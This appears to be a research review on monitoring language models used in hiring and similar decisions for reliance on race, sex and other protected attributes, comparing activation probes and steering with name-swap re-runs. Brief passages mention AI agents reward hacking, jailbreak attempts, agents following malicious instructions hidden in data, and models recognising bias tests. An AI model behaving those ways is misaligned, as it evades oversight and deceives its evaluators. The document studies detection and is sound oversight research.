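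The same arrangement could work for hiring, but the second stage would need to re-run the uncertain cases with the applicant's race changed or neutralised. A language model can recognise a request for malware by reading it, but it cannot tell from a résumé and a "No" whether race affected the decision.

The thresholds would have to change too. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because attacks are very rare. But reliance on a protected attribute may be common in a biased model, and a missed case can mean someone doesn't get a job.

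### After the model has changed

A company may compress its model to save money or train it further on its own data. This can slightly change what the model's activations mean, but the probe stays the same.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether linear probes still work after a model is updated. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information such as names and addresses, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan trained them on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

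Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, did little harm to the probes. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons showed a large drop in probe performance, and no probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of comparisons and pushed about one probe in seven below 0.70. Probes performed worst when the model was quantised and then fine-tuned.

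The personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature of the text, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad concept such as harmfulness. Some of the updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently, so the comparison is not quite even. A probe that recognises sex from a first name may resemble the personal-information probes more than the others, but Duan did not test demographic attributes.

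Most of the lost information was still there. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the result to the original probe:

score = probe(A × new activations)

This repaired all 111 failures in a test of 216 cases. A failure counted as repaired if the method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. That is a modest standard, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC, at about 0.86.

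### Thresholds that drift unnoticed

The alarm can fail even when the probe's AUROC is good. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes harmless cases over a fixed threshold, as with the cut-offs in the X-ray models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found large shifts in probes' false-positive rates when public models were updated. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with a later release. In the worst case, an update to Mistral 7B raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At those rates, an employer checking 10,000 decisions that didn't rely on the protected attribute would get about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100.

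Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. The probe detected 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, and AUROC again barely changed. This failure is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alerts.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, which mostly compared base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. The second part mostly tested updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate doubled in two of nine tests and more than halved in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two parts also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. None of the 18 probes had failed by Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

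Resetting the threshold is a simple remedy. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts they had used to set the original threshold, ran them through the new model and chose a new threshold. In all nine tests in the first part, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target, for example 1.02% instead of 1%. Duan's repair, realigning the activations, was less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate. One version left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test, and another did so in about half of them.

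These repairs are harder to apply to reliance because a model update can make the old test labels wrong. Whether a hiring decision relied on sex depends on the model as well as the résumé, whereas a harmless prompt is still harmless after an update. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that training base models to follow instructions shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds.

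Realignment could therefore make an old probe recognise women's résumés again, while the new model gives sex more weight than the old one did. The employer would have to recalculate the slopes on the new model and repeat the name swaps to find out which decisions now depend on sex. It would need those results to identify the unaffected decisions and use them to reset the threshold.

### The same model on different hardware settings

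A model's activations are not perfectly repeatable, even without an update. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the machine is processing at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three open models, across different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision.

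Probes that read the prompt changed only 0.076% of their verdicts between runs, or about one in 1,300. Probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer changed 2.8%, mainly because rounding had led the model to write different words. The rate was 12.9% where the words differed and 0.15% where they matched. At the highest precision, changing only the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

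Average accuracy hid most of these changes. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by 0.3 percentage points, but nine times that share of verdicts changed, because about as many became correct as became incorrect. An applicant can therefore be flagged in one run and not in the next even when average accuracy is stable. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

If a monitor compares a normal run with a neutralised one and the two runs use different batch sizes, rounding alone could flip a borderline "Yes" to "No", and the monitor would count the flip as reliance. Running both under identical settings removes much of that risk. Khatri's probes did easier tasks than a hiring monitor would, with fewer cases close to the threshold, and ran at batch sizes that were small for a commercial service.

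### Moving a probe to another model

An employer that switches to a different model normally has to build its probe again, because the numbers in one model's activations have no fixed relation to those in another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text through its similarity to a shared set of examples, called anchors. They run the same anchors, usually 300 of them, through both models. For each new text they join the activations from all layers into one long list, u, and measure its angle to the corresponding list for each anchor, v:

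angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

The probe reads these 300 angles. Since the tenth angle always refers to the tenth anchor, a probe trained on one model can read the angles from another without labelled examples from the new model, even if the two models differ in size.

Bakker and Louizos tested probes that predicted a model's answers to trivia questions, the correct answers, whether its responses were unsafe, and whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be right. On average, transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of the original advantage over guessing, depending on the task. The anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning, and a shorter prompt changed the AUROC of the transferred trivia probes by only about one point out of 100. Like reliance, some of these targets concern what the model will do and not only what the text contains.

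Some transferred probes failed, however, and detecting the failures required labelled examples from the new model. Transferred probes for mathematical correctness performed almost at chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52, although a probe trained directly on that model reached 0.79. The result was similar for one set of trivia questions on a small Llama model. In both cases the information was present, but in a form that the transferred probe could not use. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos allowed only 10% false positives.

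Protected attributes might be a hard case for this method. Two résumés for the same job can differ only in a first name, so the angles between them may mostly reflect occupation and experience. Pairs of anchors that are identical except for the name might make the attribute easier to read, but Bakker and Louizos did not study demographic attributes.

### Tests for a demographic probe

Testers of a reliance monitor should repeat the name swaps on each new model and prompt, and keep whole conditions, such as an occupation or a prompt, out of the training data. If résumés for accountants and nurses appear in both the training and test sets, the results will provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform on electricians. Changing one feature at a time, such as the layout, the stated acceptance rate or an explicit mention of race, would avoid the confusion in Nguyen and Tan's comparison.

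When a probe fails in a new condition, training a fresh one there helps explain why. If the fresh probe works, the representation has changed and the employer can probably repair the monitor. If the fresh probe also fails, the signal may be missing from the text, or the test may be too small to detect it.

To check the monitor on long files, the tester could put the applicant's name at the beginning, middle or end of records of increasing length, and add other people's names as decoys. The monitor should respond to the decoys only if changing them changes the decision. In medical records, relatives mentioned in the family history would make realistic decoys.

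Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate takes more data than most bias studies have used. If the true rate is 1%, a tester would expect about ten false alarms among 1,000 unaffected decisions, and the uncertainty range for the estimated rate would be roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. With 5,000 decisions, the range would narrow to between 0.7% and 1.3%. The 111 résumés in the Karvonen and Marks experiments would produce about one false alarm, too few to set a threshold.

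The tester also needs these figures for each group separately. An overall rate of 1% could be 0.2% for men and 1.8% for women, and women's applications would then go to a human reviewer nine times as often for no good reason. The total number of applications needed grows quickly when the tester checks combinations of attributes, because an employer may have only a few dozen from, say, disabled women over 50.

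## How does reading the model compare with changing the name on the application?

An employer can test a hiring model by changing the name on an application, running the model again and comparing the answers. This counterfactual input test needs no probe and no access to the model's weights or activations, so a white-box monitor is worth building only if it detects reliance on protected attributes that the simpler test misses, or detects the same reliance with fewer resources.

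### From job advertisements to language models

Changing the name on an application is a test from labour economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a name common among White or Black Americans. Employers called back applicants with White names about 50% more often, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies, and found a gap of 1.6 points.

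An employer normally considers an application only once, so these experiments could reveal only average differences. A language model can judge the same application under both names, so we can test whether the name affected the judgment of a single applicant.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the economists' design to 14 language models. They created pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, matched them to about 6,000 real job postings, and asked each model whether to call the candidate for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of them also favoured women. Only one model dates from 2023, so the evidence that bias has reversed over time is weak, but bias can clearly run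 in either direction.

The gaps are much smaller than the share of decisions that changed with the name. Llama 3.1 8B had the 3.0-point gap, but its answer depended on the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that it accepted only the Black candidate in about 2,180 pairs and only the White candidate in about 1,460. An audit reports the difference between these two counts, whereas a monitor would have to catch both sets of decisions.

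In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The eight models they tested generally gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings. A later version of the study covered 11 models, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, the differences were often just a few percentage points.

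Other recent audits found little or no difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests based on job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Only the names differed, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain, signalling race and sex by name or stating them outright. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, but the first part of their study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids.

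Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste Indian names more often, and another in which changing the gender, caste or region suggested by a name had no significant effect on ratings of interview transcripts.

The prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic details about a company. But *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) used weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit to try to provoke bias in three current models, and race and gender still had very small effects. The models probably differ too, so an employer can't assume a published result applies to its own system.

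### When the test misleads

A model that cannot judge candidates at all will treat every name alike. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Testers can check for this by including candidates who clearly differ in quality. They can also plant an artificial bias and see whether the test finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered most of a large planted bias, but could not distinguish the smallest biases they planted from zero.

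Random variation causes the opposite problem, because models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite measurements of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. They also mention their earlier audit, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers to an identical prompt. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

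The format of the question also matters. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, the ratio of minority to Anglo selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule of thumb. When ties were an option, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first helped a candidate about twice as much as the largest demographic effect, though the difference could be due to chance.

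Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed four candidates who differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, comparing otherwise identical applications side by side reveals little about how a model treats real ones.

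### Names, dialects and labels give different answers

A name is only one way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million prompts. The prompts signalled a user's race through a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and gender through any of these except dialect. Three models then advised the user on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer was breaking the law.

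In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race pointed to bias in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain, and the result was the same for gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

A name swap may find no bias because the model inferred very little from the names. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users labelled as Black, but only 10% of those who wrote in dialect and 9% to 36% of those with names common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues got recognition rates that were usually above 90% by choosing first and last names that strongly signalled race and gender.

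A name can suggest social class, age or national origin as well as race, and changing the dialect of a request also changes its grammar and formality. Using several names per group helps separate the effect of race from the effect of any single name, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the names for one group suggest a poorer background.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the race a model guessed significantly predicted its advice in seven of the nine combinations, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race they had tried to signal. This supports monitoring what the model has inferred, although they asked the models for a guess and did not read their activations. OLMo2 never guessed that users writing in dialect were Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other models' advice. A monitor that tracks a race direction might miss this kind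 of disparity entirely.

Another weakness of name swaps is that they leave proxies in the application. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés that listed the same language and differed only in a section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were obvious, and their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

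However, the clues hardly affected the models' assessments. Chen and Xiao put any common effect on suitability scores below 0.13 points out of 100. This is another case of encoding without detectable reliance. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the teaching applications barely changed the gaps in outcomes between groups, and that models could still infer race and gender. Those gaps could reflect reliance on the inferred attributes or real differences between the applicants, and swapping names can't distinguish between these explanations.

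### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the whole idea of a counterfactual test. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a White man. Like a researcher running a résumé experiment, he changes the outward sign of race, keeps the person the same and observes what happens.

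Kohler-Hausmann argues that this logic misunderstands race. In her view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories and still give them their meaning, so race affects how people interpret a person's other traits. If an applicant called Jamal with a degree from Howard University became White, his name and degree would no longer have the same social meaning. She therefore holds that no version of him differs only in race, and that a test meant to isolate race reduces it to a sign such as skin colour or a name.

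*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex and to the causal diagrams that computer scientists use to define fairness. Those diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change a cause without altering the other causal relationships. If educational history and occupation are part of what makes sex a social category, there may be no separate "sex" variable to change.

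Defenders of causal tests have offered several replies. Greiner and Rubin propose changing the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and test each one separately, while Weinberger focuses on the signals of race. Greiner and Rubin's reply fits résumé experiments well, because employers can respond only to what they perceive. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge it in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* over the difficulty of specifying what people perceive when they perceive race.

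*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) keeps race as a cause but places it at a higher level of description than the features that make it up. The paper compares race to the colour red in an experiment with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Swapping a crimson object for a cyan one changes the colour from red to blue, and that change always involves changing the particular shade. Likewise, changing an applicant's race means changing some of the features that make it up, such as a name or a college. The tester has to state which features count as part of race, and others can then dispute that choice.

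The description works if different ways of making the change have the same effect. Crimson and scarlet both make the bird peck, so we can say that red causes pecking. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate agreement, but the results from Tonneau and colleagues are far from even that. If dialect and an explicit label shift a model's advice in opposite directions, saying that "race" caused the shift hides the fact that the model responded to two different things.

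Changing a model's activations avoids part of the objection that nobody can change a person's race in isolation. A researcher can move the activations along one direction and leave every perpendicular component unchanged. This comes close to the experiment Greiner and Rubin had in mind, because it directly changes the decision-maker's representation of race.

The objection also applies when the researcher has to say what the direction represents. A direction built from names and one built from dialect reflect different assumptions about what race consists of. Suppose a race direction also responds to Howard University. Someone who regards the college as a separate qualification will call this contamination, but someone who thinks attending a historically Black college is part of what race means in America will not. A researcher who trains the direction on pairs that differ only in name is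 choosing the first view rather than establishing it by measurement.

The problem of Jamal's degree also has a technical counterpart. Neutralising race inside the model while leaving everything else in place can push activations outside their normal range, as Grant and colleagues showed, so the model's answer after the edit may be weak evidence about its original decision.

A monitor's builder can respond by listing which features count as part of race and checking whether names, labels and other cues give similar reliance scores. That would not satisfy Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that calling something discrimination is a moral judgement as well as a description. On her view, reading the model or changing the name could supply evidence about what influenced the model, but someone would still have to argue that the influence was wrong.

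### Steering against input changes in four tasks

Cyberey and colleagues compared the two methods most directly. They steered activations along gender and race directions, as described earlier, and compared the effect with that of changing the text. They used three general-purpose models with seven or eight billion parameters, plus a model specialised in law, finance or medicine where relevant.

In the credit task, the models rated 1,000 real German loan applicants as good or bad risks, and the text comparison stated each applicant's gender. In the admissions task, taken from Nguyen and Tan, the text comparison used first names. The medical task used exam questions whose answers should not depend on the patient's gender or ethnicity. The judicial task gave the models a single sentence spoken by a defendant, in either African American dialect or mainstream English, and asked whether to convict.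 A second version asked whether the penalty should be life in prison or death.

In admissions and medicine, most models showed a difference of less than one percentage point under both methods. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks partly to check that steering does not find bias everywhere, and the results suggest that it doesn't. The results differed on the credit task. The table shows how gender affected the average probability of a "bad credit" verdict, in percentage points. A minus sign means that women received fewer bad verdicts.

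| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 or −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama, stating the applicant's gender had little effect, while steering suggested that gender mattered much more. To find out which was right, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female in US birth records. The most strongly gendered names had nearly as large an effect as steering. In the finance model, stating gender had shifted results in the opposite direction from steering, but the names shifted them in the same direction as steering. The paper gives two different figures for Qwen when gender was stated.

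This is good evidence that steering detected something real about gender in the credit task. The names were ordinary text, so their effect can't be a side effect of editing activations. The names' positions along the gender direction also correlated fairly well with the birth records (0.70 to 0.82).

The close match in size is less convincing. The steering score is a slope, so it measures the change from neutral to one end of the scale. Moving from the masculine end to the feminine end covers twice that distance, so Llama's change would be about 10 points if the effect is linear. The comparison between names covers the full difference between men and women. The two figures would match only if real names moved the activations about half as far as the steering did, and Cyberey and colleagues did not establish this.

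The match also depends on the most strongly gendered names. When the test included slightly less gendered names, the effect in Llama fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, much closer to the 0.7 points for stated gender. A name that belongs to women nine times out of ten still reads as a woman's name, so the sharp fall suggests that the most strongly gendered names might also differ in another way, such as the age or origin associated with them.

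Cyberey and colleagues also argue that steering is more consistent than changing the text, because directions from two different datasets gave similar results. For gender, however, the two directions were almost parallel in most models, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.97 (1 means identical). They should therefore give similar results whether or not they represent gender correctly.

The results on the judicial task are harder to explain. The next table shows the difference in conviction rates in percentage points. A plus sign means the model convicted Black defendants more often. One steering direction came from dialect and the other from texts that people wrote as members of different racial groups.

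| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, from dialect | Steering, from identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B (law) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Stating that a defendant was Black made every model 6 to 15 points less likely to convict, but steering towards the Black end of the race direction made every model more likely to convict. This may be because developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, while steering exposes a bias that this training left in place and that explicit labels hide.

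Another explanation is that the race direction captures something else, such as informal speech, which makes a defendant seem less credible. Using identity texts should reduce this problem, and three of the four models gave similar results with both directions. But the law model's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6, perhaps because its two directions came from different layers. Cyberey and colleagues raise a third possibility, that changing the dialect did not change the represented race as intended, because the models often associated a sentence with a group other than its labelled one.

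Cyberey and colleagues did not repeat the names check that supported steering in the credit task, though it could help here too. They could have added names with different racial associations to the judicial prompts to see whether conviction rates follow the stated labels or the steering. They also did not steer along a direction for informal speech built only from White speakers, which would test the other explanation.

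Both measurements could also be correct, because they concern different inputs. The steering tests used prompts that did not state the defendant's race. If a real case file states it, the model's response to the label is part of how it decides, and a monitor calibrated on files without labels could report the effect of race with the wrong sign. A live monitor therefore has to measure reliance on a protected attribute using the application as the model received it.

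An average sensitivity does not show that a model relied on gender in a particular applicant's case. Effects in opposite directions cancel out, and an average of 5 points could come from a large effect on a few applicants. Cyberey and colleagues report only averages, although their method produces the data for individual estimates. They steered every application from a neutral point, so their results show how the model would respond to different genders, but not how much the applicant's own apparent gender had affected the verdict.

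### Re-running every live decision

An employer could turn the name swap into a runtime monitor by re-running every live decision with different names. Unlike an audit, this would use the real application and prompt. Each version would also go to the model separately, without the row of otherwise identical candidates that makes many audits recognizable as tests.

Swapping the name once per applicant, the simplest version of the test, would raise too many false alarms. Suppose an employer makes 10,000 decisions with a model that changes 3% of its answers on an identical re-run, and that the name changes the answer in another 1%. A single swap would flag about 400 decisions, about 300 of them by chance. Turning off the model's randomness and keeping the hardware settings identical would reduce the problem, as would comparing the probability of "Yes" instead of the final answer.

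Using several names would help further. The employer could try five names from each of two groups and compare the average margins for "Yes":

effect of the name = average margin, group 1 − average margin, group 2

Suppose the averages are 0.42 and 0.05, a difference of 0.37. If margins within each group typically vary by 0.1 from name to name, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the names clearly matter for this applicant. If they vary by 0.5, the standard error is about 0.32, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The employer wouldn't need to know the applicant's race, because it would replace the real name with names from both groups.

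This check requires ten extra runs per applicant, or twenty for four groups. Résumés usually start with the name, so the model would have to process almost the whole document again each time. That may be practical for a short résumé, but less so for a long medical record. The software would also have to replace every trace of the old name and gender, including email addresses, titles and pronouns. Gaebler and colleagues had to combine manual and automatic editing to do this, and they also replaced colleges and removed mentions of a husband or wife.

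Re-running the model with a different name can reveal differences that a score for "Yes" or "No" would miss. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and found that changing the name mainly affected how the summaries evaluated candidates, not the facts they included from the résumé. If a recruiter decides after reading such a summary, a reviewer could compare the two versions and see whether "solid" became "exceptional". A white-box monitor would need a separate measure of tone to detect that change.

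| | Reading or editing activations | Re-running with other names |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per decision | Very little for a probe, a gradient calculation for a slope, up to one more run to neutralise | One run per name, so ten or more for a reliable result |
| Access needed | The model's weights and activations | Inputs and outputs, preferably with probabilities |
| Proxies | Can detect a proxy if the model turns it into a representation of the attribute | Misses proxies unless the tester changes them too |
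| Individual or group finding | Can give an individual score, but published tests mostly report averages | Can give an individual finding if there are enough repeats |
| Ease of explanation | Difficult, because someone has to show what the direction represents | Easy, because anyone can compare two answers to the same application |
| Likely false alarms | The direction overlaps with a legitimate qualification | Random variation, or a name that also signals class or origin |

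The recruiters who paste résumés into ChatGPT could only test it by changing the name. A company that runs its own model could use both methods, first reading the model to score each case for reliance, then changing the name and re-running only the cases with high or uncertain scores. It should also re-run a random sample of the others to find cases the scores miss.

If changing the name changes the answer but neutralising the direction does not, the direction may be incomplete, or the model may be responding to something else about the names. If only neutralising changes the answer, the model may have inferred race from a college or a hobby, which is the case that justifies a white-box monitor. But a direction that overlaps with experience would produce the same pattern. A reviewer could distinguish these two explanations by removing the suspected proxy from the application and running the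 model again. If the reliance score falls towards zero, the proxy was probably the source. If it stays high on an application with no remaining clues to race, the direction itself is suspect.

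## What would it take to run such a monitor on live decisions?

A brief search of research papers and the web found no product, pilot or prototype that reads a model's activations to flag reliance on a protected attribute. The nearest design is the Causal Auditor, a speculative tool that Huang and colleagues proposed in November 2026. It would record a reviewer's concern, the edits they tried and any alternative explanations, but would not check every decision.

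TalkTuner, which Huang and colleagues include in a survey of interfaces, is a dashboard that reads how a chatbot model represents a user's demographic attributes while the model is in use. It shows users this representation and lets them change it, but it does not raise alarms about decisions.

### Activation monitors that companies already run

AI companies use activation monitors for other purposes, such as detecting misuse of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic in layers. The lowest layer is activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally human responders.

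Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes detected attempts to get round a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with virtually no extra computation. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind then independently published similar designs that combine probes with a larger classifier. Anthropic is also interested in probes because of concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting, in real time, AI agents that cheat on a task to earn a reward.

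The most detailed account of a commercial deployment is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent so it can filter them out. Goodfire had to train the probes on invented messages because real ones contained customers' private data. An employer might face the same restriction with job applications.

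However, the Rakuten probes read a small "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside the model that answers it. This works for detecting phone numbers because whether a message contains one doesn't depend on which model reads it. Reliance does depend on the model that makes the decision, so probes on a sidecar could detect a woman's name in a résumé but not whether the name was the reason she was denied an interview.

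Monitoring tools in general are also less developed for fairness than for other problems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications and found that technical matters, such as a model's performance and changes in its data, get much more attention and have more mature tools than responsible use.

### From activations to a flag

If an employer runs its own screening model, monitoring software can save the model's activations while it reads a résumé, calculate a reliance score for each protected attribute, and compare each score with a threshold before the answer reaches a recruiter. Khatri's results suggest that monitoring the prompt rather than the model's written answer would also make the flags more stable from run to run.

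The employer has to decide whether its limit on false alarms applies to each check or to each applicant. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that if checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks on the same case have a 40% chance of producing at least one. With independent checks, an employer that monitors race, sex, age and disability at a 2% false-alarm rate each would wrongly flag nearly 8% of unaffected applicants. Someone who applied for five jobs would go through 20 checks and have a 33% chance of a false flag.

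Setting the threshold takes a minimum number of unaffected decisions. The most cautious choice is to put it at the highest score among them. If α is the false-alarm rate the employer will accept, the chance that this threshold is still too low is (1 − α)ᵐ, where m is the number of unaffected decisions. To keep that chance below δ, the employer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With both α and δ at 5%, this gives 59 decisions. A false-alarm rate of 2% requires 149, and 1% requires 299. The decisions must be independent, so eight versions of the same résumé count as one. They must also come from applications similar to those the monitor will be used on.

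A monitor may catch very little even when its threshold is set correctly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in its data. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold intended for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Related monitors with thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. The paper treats this test as inconclusive because it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases required in advance. In two other tests, monitors detected 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

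### What to do with a flagged decision

Holding a flagged decision for a person to review helps only if the reviewer corrects the mistake. Huang and colleagues cite research in which explaining an AI system's output often had a negligible effect on people's over-reliance on it. Interfaces that made people think through the explanation worked better, as did explanations that users had requested or that appeared when the system behaved unexpectedly. This research is about AI advice in general, so it does not show how often a recruiter would overturn a biased rejection after a warning.

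It does suggest that a reviewer should judge the application before seeing the model's answer. The employer might also remove the applicant's name, because the reviewer may be biased, like the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

Munigety worked through the economics of human review for an imaginary customer-service system, in which a monitor sends suspect email drafts to a senior member of staff. He assumed that 2% of drafts contained an error, that each error reaching a customer cost $50 and that reviewing a correct draft cost $0.42. The expected cost per 1,000 drafts was

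cost = 1,000 × [e(1 − D) × $50 + (1 − e)F × $0.42]

where e is the error rate, D the share of errors detected and F the false-alarm rate. The best monitor reduced the cost from $1,000 to $8.96. But the task was the simple one of working out which of two people a sentence referred to, and the formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error the monitor detects. If a hiring monitor detects 80% of reliant decisions and reviewers correct half of those, it prevents only 40% of them.

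The formula also includes only the company's losses. When a hiring model wrongly rejects someone, the applicant bears most of the loss. An employer that minimised its own losses might therefore choose a threshold that misses many cases.

In an emergency department, waiting for someone to review a flagged decision could do more harm than the original error. It might be safer to act on the more urgent of the original and neutralised answers while a nurse checks the flag.

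The employer could instead re-run the application with the attribute neutralised and use that answer. This is quick and doesn't depend on a reviewer, but the edit can change more than the attribute's influence. Karvonen and Marks's edit to Gemma-3 12B, for example, also made the model more lenient. If an employer used that edit only for flagged applicants, those applicants would face a more lenient screener than everyone else. Applying the edit to every applicant, as Karvonen and Marks do, avoids this problem. The monitor would then only need to look for reliance that the edit had missed. In medicine, neutralising sex could also remove the reason for an urgent pregnancy check.

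The last option is to log the flag and let the decision stand. This does nothing for the applicant, but it suits a new monitor whose error rates are still unknown. The employer can compare the logged flags with the results of later name-swap tests before letting the monitor affect decisions.

### Where the calibration labels would come from

To measure detection and false-alarm rates, the employer needs examples of decisions that did and did not rely on the attribute, which it can get by swapping names on past applications. It re-runs each application under several names from each group and labels the decision "reliant" if the group clearly affects the result. It then calculates the reliance score for each original application and checks how well the scores match the labels.

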